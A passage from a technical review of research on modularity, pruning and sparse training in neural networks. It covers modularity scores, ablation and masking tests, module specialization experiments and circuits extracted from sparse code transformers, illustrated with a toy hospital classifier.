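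Patil and colleagues ran 36 trials for each function, combining three widths, three depths and four random starts. According to their slides, the method succeeded in 36, 35, 36 and 36 trials on four simple functions. One of the four had no separable parts, so the correct answer was a single module, which shows that the method doesn't split every function into several modules.

The method succeeded less often when sub-functions shared more of their inputs or when fewer outputs used them. For a function with five levels, networks that were deep enough revealed all the sub-functions, while shallower ones merged the middle and final steps into one module. The merged version may also be correct, because the same Boolean function can have several correct diagrams with different numbers of levels. The drawing therefore depends on the depth the researcher chose as well as on the task. With real data,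 nobody could tell from the drawing alone which of the two was responsible for a given module.

Patil and colleagues also tried two tasks with handwritten digits. In the easier one, the network received two images side by side and had to classify both. In 33 of 36 trials, it split into two completely separate modules and classified the digits with about 99% accuracy. This is the best result for modular pruning in these demonstrations, because the separation guarantees that one image's pixels can't affect the other's classification.

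The task was unusually favourable, though, since neither classification needed information from the other image. The result also doesn't explain why the network classifies a digit as a 3 instead of an 8, because all the pixels of an image still enter the same module.

The harder task did require combining information. The network saw images of two digits from 0 to 7 and had to compute three Boolean functions of their values in binary. Pruning usually revealed three output modules and, in deeper networks, a module for each image. But the units in the middle layers rarely separated and often ended up in one large cluster. Patil and colleagues suspect that their networks weren't deep enough. The drawing was therefore least informative between the recognition of the digits and the final answer, where explaining the decision requires the most detail.

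For the digit tasks, Patil and colleagues lowered the merging threshold from 90% to 60%. A researcher can check whether a threshold produces sensible modules when the answer is known, but a hospital trying to discover feature subgroups in its own data would have no known answer to check against.

### Making modules visible during training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing Is Believing*, tried to get networks to form visible modules while they train. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), starts from the observation that long connections between neurons cost a brain energy, space and time. It therefore gives every unit a position on a plane and makes long connections expensive:

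total loss = prediction error + λ × (sum of length × |weight| over all connections + a similar term for biases)

The constant λ sets how much the network's simplicity counts relative to its accuracy. In the experiments with formulas, each layer was 2 wide and the gap between layers was 0.1. A connection straight to the next layer was 0.1 long, and one across almost the full width was about 2.1 long, so the penalty on the same weight could be up to 21 times as large. If all the units in a layer shared one position, the method would reduce to an ordinary L1 penalty, which is proportional to each weight's absolute value and encourages sparsity regardless of distance.

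Training alone can leave useful units stuck in the wrong places. BIMT therefore periodically (every 200 steps in most experiments) takes the units with the largest total weights and tries swapping each with others in its layer. Each unit keeps all its connections when it moves, so a swap can shorten them without changing the network's outputs.

One experiment asked a network to predict

y₁ = x₂² + sin(πx₄)

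y₂ = (x₁ + x₃)³

BIMT produced two parallel modules, one for x₂ and x₄ and the other for x₁ and x₃. It keeps the remaining weights, whereas Neural Sculpting deletes them. Liu and colleagues draw every connection and explain that the graphs look sparse only because very thin lines are invisible. The guarantee for missing paths therefore doesn't apply, although the inputs in this experiment all lay between −1 and 1, so a connection with a very small weight could pass on little from any of them.

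Liu and colleagues compared BIMT with ordinary training and with an L1 penalty. They measured structural modularity with Newman's score, which is the share of connection strength inside modules minus the share expected there if the wiring were random. The table gives averages over five random starts. Percentages are accuracies, and the other performance figures are losses, where lower is better.

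| Task | Ordinary training | BIMT | Modularity: ordinary | Modularity: L1 | Modularity: BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent formulas | 0.0052 | 0.0074 | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Formulas with shared terms | 0.000011 | 0.000080 | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| Formula with an intermediate step | 0.00012 | 0.0013 | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| Two crescents of points | 100% | 100% | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 |
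| Addition modulo 59 | 100% | 100% | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 |
| Permutations of four objects | 100% | 100% | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 |
| Regression by a small transformer | 0.000078 | 0.00018 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.5% | 98.2% | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

The classifiers lost almost no accuracy. The losses on two of the formula tasks were about 7 and 11 times higher than with ordinary training, but the errors were still small. For the formula with an intermediate step, the typical error grew from about 0.01 to about 0.04.

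On all three formula tasks, the L1 penalty alone produced most of the increase in modularity, and the distance penalty added fairly little. The distance penalty and the swaps mattered more on handwritten digits, the only task here with real data, but the final modularity score was only 0.238, making this one of the least modular networks.

Sparse networks often score high on modularity by chance, so *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* compares each network with shuffled versions of equal sparsity. Separate modules also don't necessarily perform different functions. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues later trained networks to form separate clusters, which made the circuits smaller but didn't make the clusters more specialized by task.

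Liu and colleagues report that the drawings can be quite sensitive to the random initialization, although they share a common overall structure. They describe all their tasks as toy problems and leave open whether BIMT would work on larger ones. Zhang later found that pruning a larger network, a vision transformer, made its weights more modular but did not make the circuits for individual classes any smaller.

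### Names for the parts

When the mathematics of a task is known, people can use it to check the names they give to units. The most convincing case is the permutation task, in which the network had to predict the result of doing two rearrangements of four objects in a row. The 24 possible rearrangements can be represented by 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries, and the BIMT network ended up with nine active units in its input layer. One of these units had the value 1 for every rearrangement that takes an even number of swaps and −1 for every one that takes an odd number, so "sign unit" is an accurate name for it, at least as a description of its values.

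The units were harder to label in the small transformer, a miniature version of the architecture behind language models. It had to infer w from one example of a relationship y = wx, then predict y for a new x. Several active units had values that correlated with w, but none determined it exactly. Liu and colleagues found that certain pairs of units together encoded w nonlinearly. Labelling one of these units "w" because of the correlation would have been partly wrong, even though the network was sparse enough to draw.

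Addition modulo 59 works like a clock with 59 hours, and the drawing of the network trained on it showed three modules. When Liu and colleagues disabled them one at a time, accuracy dropped from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. They compare the modules to voters in a majority vote. The experiment shows that the network needs all three modules, but if each were usually right on its own, accuracy should drop less when one is disabled. The figures may fit better with modules that each narrow down the possible answers, so that only the three together single out the right one. The drawing is consistent with both explanations.

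In the early flow graphs of the digit classifier, many first-layer units seemed to rule digits out. Two of them, for example, responded strongly to the foot of a 7, near the bottom edge of the image, and counted against a 1. One reader of the graphs proposed that this was a side effect of the dataset centring each digit by its centre of mass. A 7 has most of its ink at the top, so centring places its foot lower than the foot of a 1.

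If that is right, "not a 1" describes the unit's role only for images centred in this way, and the unit should be much less useful when each digit is centred by its outline instead. The drawing was valuable here because it suggested an explanation specific enough to test, though that test still needs to be done.

In the version with the unpruned first layer, the logit for the digit 2 was about −2.39 for every image, so the network answered "2" whenever the other nine logits were all lower than that. Liu and colleagues' network for telling apart two crescents of points also had a default class, because its six useful hidden units all connected to the output for the other class. In the digit network, no pixel can affect the logit for 2, so explaining why an image is classified as a 2 requires the graphs for the other nine digits rather than the graph for 2.

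## Measurements: do modules in the weights do separate jobs?

A drawing shows only one network, so to find out how common modules are, researchers have scored many networks on how cleanly their weight graphs divide into modules and compared the scores with those of randomized networks. Other experiments test whether the modules do different parts of the task. Many trained networks are somewhat more modular than expected by chance, but in the best-controlled experiment, the modules did clearly different jobs only when they were almost completely separate.

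### Scoring a division into modules

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* both use a score called the normalized cut, or n-cut. To calculate it, take one module and add up the strengths of all the lines at each of its units. Part of that total belongs to lines that leave the module. The n-cut is the sum of these shares over all modules:

n-cut = Σₖ (strength of the lines leaving module k) ÷ (total strength of the lines at module k's units)

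Dividing the n-cut by the number of modules gives the average share that leaves a module. It is 0% if the modules are completely separate.

Take the small hospital network from the theory section, with A = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + 0.1x₃), B = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and an "admit" logit of 2A − B. Put temperature, white cell count, A and the logit in one module, and blood pressure, pulse and B in the other. Two lines cross between them, with strengths of 0.1 (blood pressure to A) and 1 (B to the logit). The strengths at the units add up to 9.1 in the first module and 5.1 in the second, so

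n-cut = 1.1/9.1 + 1.1/5.1 ≈ 0.34

and the average share leaving a module is about 17%. Most of that comes from the line between B and the logit, which is harmless because B has to reach the logit somehow. The line from blood pressure into A makes up only 9% of the crossing strength, although it carried 20 of the example patient's 23 points.

A real network has too many possible divisions to try them all. Spectral clustering finds a good one by giving each unit a few coordinates, taken from the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the line strengths, and grouping units whose coordinates are close together. Each of these eigenvectors gives every unit a number as close as possible to the average of its neighbours' numbers, weighted by line strength, so strongly connected units get similar numbers. If the modules are completely separate, all the units in a module can have exactly the same number,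 which makes the grouping trivial.

The researcher has to choose the number of modules in advance. The earlier paper mostly used 4 and the later one 12. The algorithm always returns as many modules as the researcher asked for, whether or not the network has any.

Liu and colleagues instead used Newman's score, usually written Q, which is the share of connection strength inside modules minus the share expected by chance. For g modules of equal size, Q can be at most 1 − 1/g, which is 0.5 for two modules and 0.9 for ten. A Q of 0.4 is therefore 80% of the maximum for two modules but only about 44% of the maximum for ten.

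### Why the comparison is with a shuffled network

Deleting most of a network's weights makes the rest easier to divide, even if they contain no structure. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* reports results for networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks were unable to learn. Pruning 90% of the weights lowered the average n-cut from 10.29 to 9.34. Randomly shuffling the weights within each layer of the pruned networks gave an n-cut of 9.33, so the whole improvement came from having fewer weights rather than from their arrangement.

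A shuffled network has the same number of weights in each layer as the unshuffled one, with the same sizes, so it shows what sparsity alone would produce. If a pruned network were compared with its dense original instead, pruning would appear to create structure that isn't there.

The comparison with shuffled networks also depends on the number of modules. When the researchers divided pruned digit classifiers into two modules, only about 17% of the connection strength left a module on average, but the shuffled networks divided just as cleanly. The two-way split that cuts the least connection strength may be the one between early and late layers, which would not be evidence about groups of input features. With 4, 7 or 10 modules, most of the trained networks divided more cleanly than all of their shuffles.

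### Which networks beat their shuffles

The main experiments used fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, and convolutional networks of several sizes. The researchers trained five networks of each kind and compared each network with 50 shuffled versions. All networks in the table except the first group are pruned to 90% sparsity. VGG is a larger convolutional design, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An L2 penalty is like an L1 penalty but uses the squares of the weights. Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training, which makes the network less likely to memorize its examples.

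| Network | Average share leaving a module | Same share after shuffling | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected, unpruned | 84% | 85% | 5 of 5 |
| Digits, fully connected | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| The same with dropout | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| The same with an L2 penalty | 69% | 72% | 3 of 5 |
| The same with an L1 penalty | 84% | 23% | 0 of 5 |
| Digits, small convolutional | 87% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
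| CIFAR-10, VGG | 68% | 30% | 0 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG with dropout | 53% | 66% | 5 of 5 |

The pruned digit classifiers are consistently more modular than their shuffles, but the difference is small. With twelve modules of equal size, about 92% of a module's connection strength would go to other modules if connections were placed without regard to module boundaries. Pruning and dropout together only reduced this to 70%. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Their modules are far less separate than those in the hospital drawing.

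Dropout had the most consistent effect in the fully connected networks, making them more modular. The researchers had expected it to make them less modular, because it should encourage each unit to rely on many others in case some of them drop out. They don't know why the opposite happened.

The results with an L1 penalty are a reason for caution about the earlier demonstrations. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, an L1 penalty alone produced much of the increase in Newman's score, but they didn't compare their networks with shuffled ones. Here, networks trained with an L1 penalty were far less modular than shuffled versions of themselves. This may be partly because shuffling such uneven weights leaves small groups of units almost cut off, which gives a very low n-cut. The researchers saw similar near-zero scores in some networks trained with an L2 penalty, considered them misleading and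 retrained those networks.

Convolutional networks gave mixed results. Small ones were never more modular after pruning than their shuffled versions. Six large networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs, were each more modular than at least 99 of 100 shuffled versions without any pruning. But the margins were sometimes tiny (34.4% against 34.9% in one network). The graphs of convolutional networks also leave out the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end, so their modules contain no input features or logits and can't show which features lead to which class.

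Both the missing connections and the sizes of the remaining weights contribute to modularity. When the researchers shuffled only the nonzero weights, which keeps the same connections but changes their strengths, the networks became less modular, though they stayed more modular than after shuffling all the weights, including the zeros.

Modularity also depended on the network having learned something. The networks trained on 60,000 noise images had learned nothing. When the researchers reduced the set to 3,000 images and trained for longer without dropout, the networks memorized all the labels. Each of the ten was then more modular than all of its shuffles, and they were about as modular as networks trained on real digits. No pixels belong together in random noise, so a network can have significant modules even when the data contain no feature subgroups.

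Two experiments tested whether modules reflect the structure of the task. In one, networks saw two digits side by side and had to give the last digit of their sum, which gave them a reason to process the halves separately. The gap in modularity between these networks and their shuffled versions was larger than for networks that saw two digits of the same class and only had to name it. In the other, the researchers mixed images of digits with images of vertical lines, expecting separate regions of the network to handle them. Such a split should have made the networks more modular than those trained on either kind of image alone, but their n-cuts fell between those for digits and those for lines.

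### The same network function with a different score

A network's weights aren't the only ones that compute its function. If z is the total that enters a ReLU, then max(0, 10z) = 10 × max(0, z). Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 therefore multiplies its value by 10, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels the change. In the hospital network, this turns unit B into

B = max(0, 10x₃ − 10x₄)

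"admit" logit = 2A − 0.1B

For every patient, the logit is exactly what it was before. But the lines from blood pressure and pulse to B are now ten times as thick, and the line from B to the logit is a tenth as thick. The crossing strength drops from 1.1 to 0.2, while the total in the second module rises from 5.1 to 40.2:

n-cut = 0.2/8.2 + 0.2/40.2 ≈ 0.03

The average share leaving a module has fallen from 17% to 1.5%. By this measure, the network went from fairly modular to almost perfectly modular without any change in how it classifies patients. Newman's Q indicates slightly less modularity, falling from 0.31 to 0.27, because one module now holds so much of the strength that chance alone would put most of it there. The two standard measures therefore give opposite results for a rescaling that made the network neither more nor less modular in any useful sense.

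*Clusterability in Neural Networks* describes this problem in a training method that rewards a low n-cut, since rescaling the units could be enough to lower the n-cut. The researchers therefore reset the scale after every training step so that the squares of each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias add up to 2. Unit B originally meets this condition and A nearly does, so the convention would favour the first score. The convention is sensible, but others would give different scores for the same function.

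Shuffling doesn't automatically solve the problem, because rescaling a unit also changes the weights being shuffled. The safest structural findings depend only on which connections exist, because rescaling doesn't change which weights are zero and so never adds or removes a path.

### Damaging modules to see what they do

The earlier of the two papers tested whether modules matter to the network by "lesioning" them, a form of zero ablation. The researchers divided a network trained on pictures of clothing into ten modules and switched off the part of each module that lay in a single layer, one part at a time. They did the same to random groups of the same number of units from that layer. Switching off some parts reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point and by more than switching off any of 100 random groups, so those parts were clearly important. Many other parts were small or made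 little difference.

The researchers also switched off these parts in pairs. If switching off part X did damage, but did no further damage once part Y was off, they inferred that everything X contributes passes through Y. This gave them a rough map of which parts depend on which. The map doesn't show what any part computes, and they wrote that their paper "provides almost no understanding of the specific function of 'modules'".

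Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, studied networks that nobody had trained to be modular. They compared each group of units from a module with 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They tested whether the group was important (switching it off lowers accuracy) and whether it was coherent (its units respond to the same thing).

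The modules included more highly damaging groups than chance would produce, according to a measure of importance based on each group's rank. In the fully connected digit classifier, the typical group did roughly 30% more damage than a random group, but in a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10 it did only about half as much damage as a random group. A few groups in the VGG network seem to have mattered a lot while most mattered little, so a large effect for one module is little evidence about the others.

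The researchers tested coherence in two ways, with different results. First, they optimized an image to excite all the units in a group as strongly as possible. If one image can excite them all, the units probably respond to related features. Groups from modules usually scored higher than random groups, but in the large ImageNet networks the typical advantage was only around 10 to 20%.

They then checked whether switching off a group harmed some classes more than others. The harm was usually more even across classes than when they switched off a random group. In the digit classifier, for example, switching off a typical group did more damage overall than switching off a random one, but the damage was spread more evenly over the ten digits. The networks trained on CIFAR-10 were a partial exception, because switching off some of their groups harmed particular classes unusually badly.

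The evidence from Hod and colleagues gives some support to the part of CRESPR's claim about how features are processed, because the units in a module tend to respond to related things. It gives very little support to the idea that particular modules contribute to particular classes. Their networks hadn't been through CRESPR's kind of pruning, which might produce more specific modules. Hod and colleagues also caution that importance and coherence are only proxies for whether a module has a job that people could understand, and they suggest using the tests to find groups of units worth examining more closely.

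### Starting from the job instead of the graph

With spectral clustering, researchers find modules first and then work out what each one does. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) instead picked a job, such as addition, and searched a trained network for the weights needed for that job.

Their method freezes all the weights and trains a mask that either keeps each weight or sets it to zero. At first, the mask keeps nearly all the weights. Training then improves the masked network's performance on the chosen job while penalizing the number of weights kept, until only the useful ones are left. The mask can't change the weights it keeps, because that could create a new function instead of finding an existing one.

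Masks are used to examine individual weights, whereas most other methods examine units. Csordás and colleagues argue that two computations can pass through the same unit while using different weights, in which case the unit does little more than carry signals for both. A graph method that assigns the whole unit to one module would miss this.

One of their networks had to add or multiply two numbers, depending on an instruction, and output the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs. The masks for the two operations overlapped a lot in the first and last layers but less in between, so the network had partly separated them. With only the "addition" weights left, the feed-forward version tended to add even when instructed to multiply.

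Another network had to do two additions, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. An engineer would build one adder and use it twice. The network instead learned two adders with little overlap:

| Weights kept | Accuracy on a + b | Accuracy on c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those needed for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those needed for a + b | 20% | 94% |

(Guessing would be right 1% of the time.) The network therefore has two largely independent parts that do the same job. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the computations are. Two separate modules in a drawing of a network may therefore reflect only how the inputs are wired, not different kinds of processing. In a hospital network, for example, the modules for temperature and pulse could both check whether a value is above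 normal.

Csordás and colleagues also report that convolutional image classifiers contain weights needed for only one class. Removing these weights significantly lowers performance on that class. Hod and colleagues found that modules aren't specific to classes, but they examined whatever groups their clustering produced, while Csordás and colleagues searched for the weights that a chosen class needs. Both findings can be right if the weights that serve a class are spread across several modules. In that case, it would be hard to explain a classification by looking at the modules.

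A successful mask also doesn't prove that the trained network used the selected weights as a unit, because researchers have found masks that turn networks with random, untrained weights into fairly good classifiers. The table's last row is stronger evidence, because when the researchers removed the weights for one addition, the network mostly kept its ability to do the other.

### Two digits and one bit

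In contrast to the experiments above, Gabriel Béna and Dan Goodman of Imperial College London controlled how modular the network was, and they used a task whose natural division they knew. They first described the experiment in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (2021) and extended it in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (*Nature Communications*, 2025).

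The network has two modules, each of which receives a different handwritten digit. If both digits are odd or both are even, the network has to output one of them, and otherwise it has to output the other. The modules can do this if each recognizes its own digit and sends the other module a single bit, the minimum needed, indicating whether that digit is odd or even. Checking whether the digits are both odd or both even requires the exclusive-or rule from the theory section, so completely separate modules would fail.

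Every unit in a module was connected to every other unit in that module, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between modules existed. The modules were recurrent, meaning they updated their values over several time steps and could exchange signals between steps. Training could change which connections between modules existed but not how many, so the researchers could set the structural modularity to any value.

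The value of Q follows from counting connections. With N units in each module, there are 2N² connections inside the modules and 2pN² between them. The share inside is

2N² / (2N² + 2pN²) = 1/(1 + p)

The two modules are the same size, so half of all connections would fall inside a module by chance. Subtracting this half gives

Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

The 2021 experiments used 100 units per module, which allows 10,000 connections in each direction.

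| p | Connections in each direction | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 0.17 |
| 0.18 | 1,800 | 0.35 |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.4999 |

Cutting the connections between modules from 1,100 to one raises Q by only 0.1, even though the modules can then exchange far less information.

Specialization was harder to measure. A new output layer trained on one module's values could recognize digits very well even when the module's internal weights were random and untrained, because the values still contained much of the original image. Béna and Goodman therefore passed each module's output through a bottleneck of five units during the main training, which is enough to carry the identity of a digit but not much of the image. They then retrained only the connections after the bottleneck to see which digit each module could recognize.

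For their second measure, they used a learned mask that kept 5% of the weights to identify those needed for a digit, then counted how many were in that digit's own module. They checked that the masks worked much better on trained networks than on random ones. The third measure was how similar a module's values stayed when its own digit was fixed and the other digit changed. In the 2025 version, they replaced the mask with an ablation test, in which they switched off one module and checked which digit became harder to recognize.

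All these measures compare a module's link to one digit with its link to the other. Suppose a new output layer can recognize a module's own digit 91% of the time and the other module's digit 82% of the time. The 2025 paper rescales accuracy so that guessing (10%) counts as 0 and perfect recognition as 1, which gives 0.9 and 0.8. If the other module also scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.8 on the first module's, specialization is only 0.1, because each module does almost as well on the other's digit as on its own.

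The networks in the 2021 experiments showed little or no specialization on any of the three measures when they had 1,800 connections in each direction, which gives a Q of 0.35. On the bottleneck and similarity measures, specialization began to rise only when fewer than 100 connections remained, at a Q above 0.49. On the mask measure, it rose earlier, but not substantially until Q reached about 0.4. Béna and Goodman found the same pattern in 2025 with modules of 25 units, where specialization was still weak at Q values above 0.4.

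According to the measurements, each module carries information about both digits, even at a Q of 0.35, which is 70% of the highest possible value for two modules. A drawing of such a network would show two dense clusters with a much thinner band of lines between them, and most people would assume that one cluster reads the first digit and the other reads the second.

The modules most likely shared information because nothing in training discouraged it. One bit would have been enough for the task, but 1,800 connections can carry far more, and extra information about the other digit can only increase a module's confidence in the answer. Reducing the number of connections makes the modules divide the work only when so few remain that the modules can hardly do otherwise.

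### What makes modules specialize

In the 2025 paper, Béna and Goodman also varied the other conditions, and several mattered as much as the connections did.

Modules specialized less when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one digit then revealed much about the other. They specialized more when their inputs came from different sets of letters, because learning to read one set then helped less with reading the other. Medical features are often strongly correlated. For example, fever tends to raise the pulse, so a module that receives temperature and another that receives pulse may well hold overlapping information even if few connections join them.

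Modules specialized more when units or connections were scarce. The number of connections between modules mattered most when each module saw only its own digit, while the number of units mattered most when both modules saw both digits. In the second case, the modules began to divide the work at about the size where one module could no longer recognize both digits by itself. This is mildly encouraging for pruning, which makes both units and connections scarce. A heavily pruned network may be more specialized than its Q suggests, though pruning that stops as soon as accuracy starts to drop could leave every module enough capacity to do a bit of everything.

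Specialization also depended on how the network produced its output. In some networks, each module gave its own answer and the network used the more confident one. In these networks, one module often made most of the decisions, which required information about both digits, while the other mainly supplied information. This counts as low specialization on the measures used. Béna and Goodman point out that it could also be seen as a division of labour between deciding and informing, which an observer looking only for "one module per digit" would have missed.

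Specialization could also change between time steps. When the modules had many connections between them, specialization collapsed as soon as they started to communicate. With noisy images, where each step brought new information, it kept falling. When only one digit was visible, both modules started to specialize in that digit. The same module therefore had different jobs depending on the input and the time step, so any single label for it is partly wrong. An ordinary feed-forward classifier has no time steps, but its modules can exchange information at each layer, so a label that fits a module's early layers may not fit its later ones.

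### How far a two-module network generalizes

Béna and Goodman showed that clearly separated modules can fail to do separate jobs, even on a task that divides neatly. Inferring specialization from a high modularity score therefore requires additional evidence. But their counterexample doesn't establish how often the inference fails in pruned classifiers, and there are reasons to think that pruned classifiers differ from the networks they studied.

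The task needs only one bit of communication between the modules, which Béna and Goodman suggest could be why specialization appeared only when the connections were extremely sparse. On a task that required the modules to exchange more information, the threshold might be at a different Q. They also acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structural modularity, and that a small network on a simple task could benefit less from specializing than a large one. They examined only the two modules they had built, so they would have missed any specialized groups of units that spanned both.

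Béna and Goodman fixed the number of connections between modules and let training make the best use of them, while pruning deletes connections that contribute little. If a task can be divided, pruning may remove the connections between modules first. This seems to have happened in Patil and colleagues' experiment with two digits side by side, where most networks separated completely. But that task required no communication between modules, whereas most diagnoses depend on combining different kinds of measurements.

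CRESPR's modules are only mostly separate, and Béna and Goodman found that structure revealed little about function in this range. Zhang's pruned vision transformers became more modular, but their circuits didn't get smaller, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to toy tasks.

Researchers can check whether a module in a pruned hospital classifier receives information it isn't supposed to use by trying to predict each excluded measurement from the module's internal values. For the "infection" module, one such measurement is the patient's pulse. Some success is expected, because temperature and white cell count are correlated with pulse. But if the module's internal values predict pulse clearly better than temperature and white cell count do by themselves, given equally good predictors, then information about the circulation is reaching the module through the weak connections. Only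 an intervention can show whether the classifier uses that information for its decision.

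## Networks trained to be sparse or modular from the start

Béna and Goodman limited the connections between modules before training began, and other researchers have tried something similar with larger networks. They hope that a network that never has many connections will learn simpler computations than one that starts training with all its connections and has most of them removed later.

The best results so far come from small language models with very few nonzero weights. In one of them, researchers understood a decision well enough to predict when the model would get it wrong. Training networks to form separate modules has worked less well.

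### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code. A transformer stores a list of numbers for every token. Each layer reads some positions in this list, called channels, and adds to others. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The MLP layers between them are small feed-forward networks that process each token separately.

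After every training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each weight matrix to zero, keeping the same share in every matrix. This share fell from 100%, usually over the first half of training, to about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could return later because the training algorithm kept calculating updates for it. Gao and colleagues gave these networks many more units than a dense network would have, to compensate for the missing connections.

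Besides making the weights sparse, Gao and colleagues allowed only a quarter of the activations to be nonzero at most locations in the network. They also added a dense lookup table that adjusts the logits based only on the latest token, so that the sparse weights didn't have to store which tokens often follow each other.

### Extracting the smallest circuit

To see how the models make decisions, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks. In each, the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, so it acts as a binary classifier. In one task, it has to continue a loop with "in" if the loop began with "for" and with a colon if it began with "while". In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

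They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. Like Csordás and colleagues, they trained a mask while leaving the model's weights alone, but their mask applied to nodes instead of individual weights. Every node has one adjustable number. If the number is positive, the node works normally, and if it is negative, the mask applies mean ablation, using the node's average over the training text. Training the mask minimizes

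error on the task + c × number of nodes kept

where the constant c sets how strongly to favour small circuits. An on/off switch has no slope for training to follow, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. Finally, a search finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches the target error. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

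Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model that were equally good at predicting Python code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any target error. Ablating only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient, at least by this test.

Part of the 16-fold difference may come from how Gao and colleagues measured circuit size. They mainly count the connections in a circuit, but their mask removes nodes. If ten units in a dense model take input from ten others, the circuit includes all 100 connections between them, even if most hardly matter. In a sparse model, most of those connections don't exist. A method that removed connections directly might find smaller circuits in the dense model too. Gao and colleagues agree that pruning connections directly would be better,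 and they describe circuit size as only a proxy for interpretability.

### From an opening quote to a closing one

For that reason, they also studied three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose tasks that looked simple, so these circuits are probably easier to understand than most. The quote-closing circuit from the background section is the clearest example of a path from input to decision:

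1. The first MLP layer processes the opening quote and sets the values of the "quote detector" and the "quote type" unit.
2. At the point where the string should end, an attention component compares a constant, called the query, with the value of the quote detector at each earlier token. The larger the product of the two, the more attention that token gets.
3. The attention component copies the quote type from the tokens that get attention and adds it to the list for the current token.
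4. A positive total favours a closing double quote and a negative total favours a single one.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose five tokens are available, the query is 1, and the quote detector is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at the other four tokens. Attention is proportional to the exponential of the product, so the opening quote gets

e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + 4e⁰) = 403 ÷ 407 ≈ 99%

When the quote type is 2, meaning a double quote, the attention component adds about 1.98 to the current token's list. For a single quote, it adds −1.98, which changes the decision.

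This supports more than a path claim, because the circuit does the task almost perfectly with every other node held at its average, and Gao and colleagues checked their descriptions of the nodes by changing the nodes' values. They also found that on ordinary Python code, some of the nodes still respond to exactly one thing but others don't, so a description that is right for this task can be incomplete for the model as a whole.

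The circuit also doesn't look much like a module. Its two MLP units and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. An algorithm that divides the weight graph into modules would be unlikely to group these parts together. The decision became readable because there were few connections to follow, which didn't require the network to split into separate groups.

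### A description that predicted mistakes

The second circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that it counts brackets in a rather crude way. One channel detects opening brackets. An attention component then gives nearly equal attention to all earlier tokens, so it computes the average of this channel:

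depth score ≈ number of opening brackets ÷ number of tokens

A second attention component applies a threshold. If the score is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15. With ten tokens, a flat list has a score of 0.1 and a nested list has a score of 0.2, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its score drops to 0.1, and the model should close it with only one bracket. The description also predicts that an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before a flat list will raise the score to 0.2, causing the model to produce two closing brackets instead of one.

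Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on inputs that hadn't been used to find the circuit, and both were correct. For long lists, they confirmed the failure in the complete model, and the mistakes varied with the value of the channel that stores the depth score. These results establish the prediction claim from the theory section, which none of the drawings of pruned networks did. Predicting the failures required knowing that the circuit averages, which a diagram showing only that brackets affect the answer would not reveal.

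Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same average, but the failure alone doesn't prove it, since other ways of counting could also fail on long lists.

The bracket circuit is less tidy than its description suggests, however. Gao and colleagues left 11 attention channels and 48 MLP units out of the account, and in a few places they removed parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. Their confidence also varies between the circuits:

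| Decision | Parts described | Connections to the rest of the model | Confidence in the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which quote closes a string | 2 MLP units, 2 attention channels | 41 | Confident |
| Whether a list is nested | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for the parts left out | Reasonably confident |
| Whether a variable is a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 | A belief from inspecting the circuit |

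For the last of these decisions, the model seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the code assigns its value. When the variable appears again, the model uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. Gao and colleagues think someone could find the quote circuit just by following its connections, without knowing the task in advance, but they doubt this for the other two circuits.

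In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several nodes that also do other things. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test of faithfulness. Jacob Drori, who trained similar models, has since questioned whether the extracted circuits show what the models really do.

### What sparse training costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Current hardware is built to multiply dense matrices and gains little from zeros scattered through them. Training also leaves many units permanently inactive, which wastes capacity.

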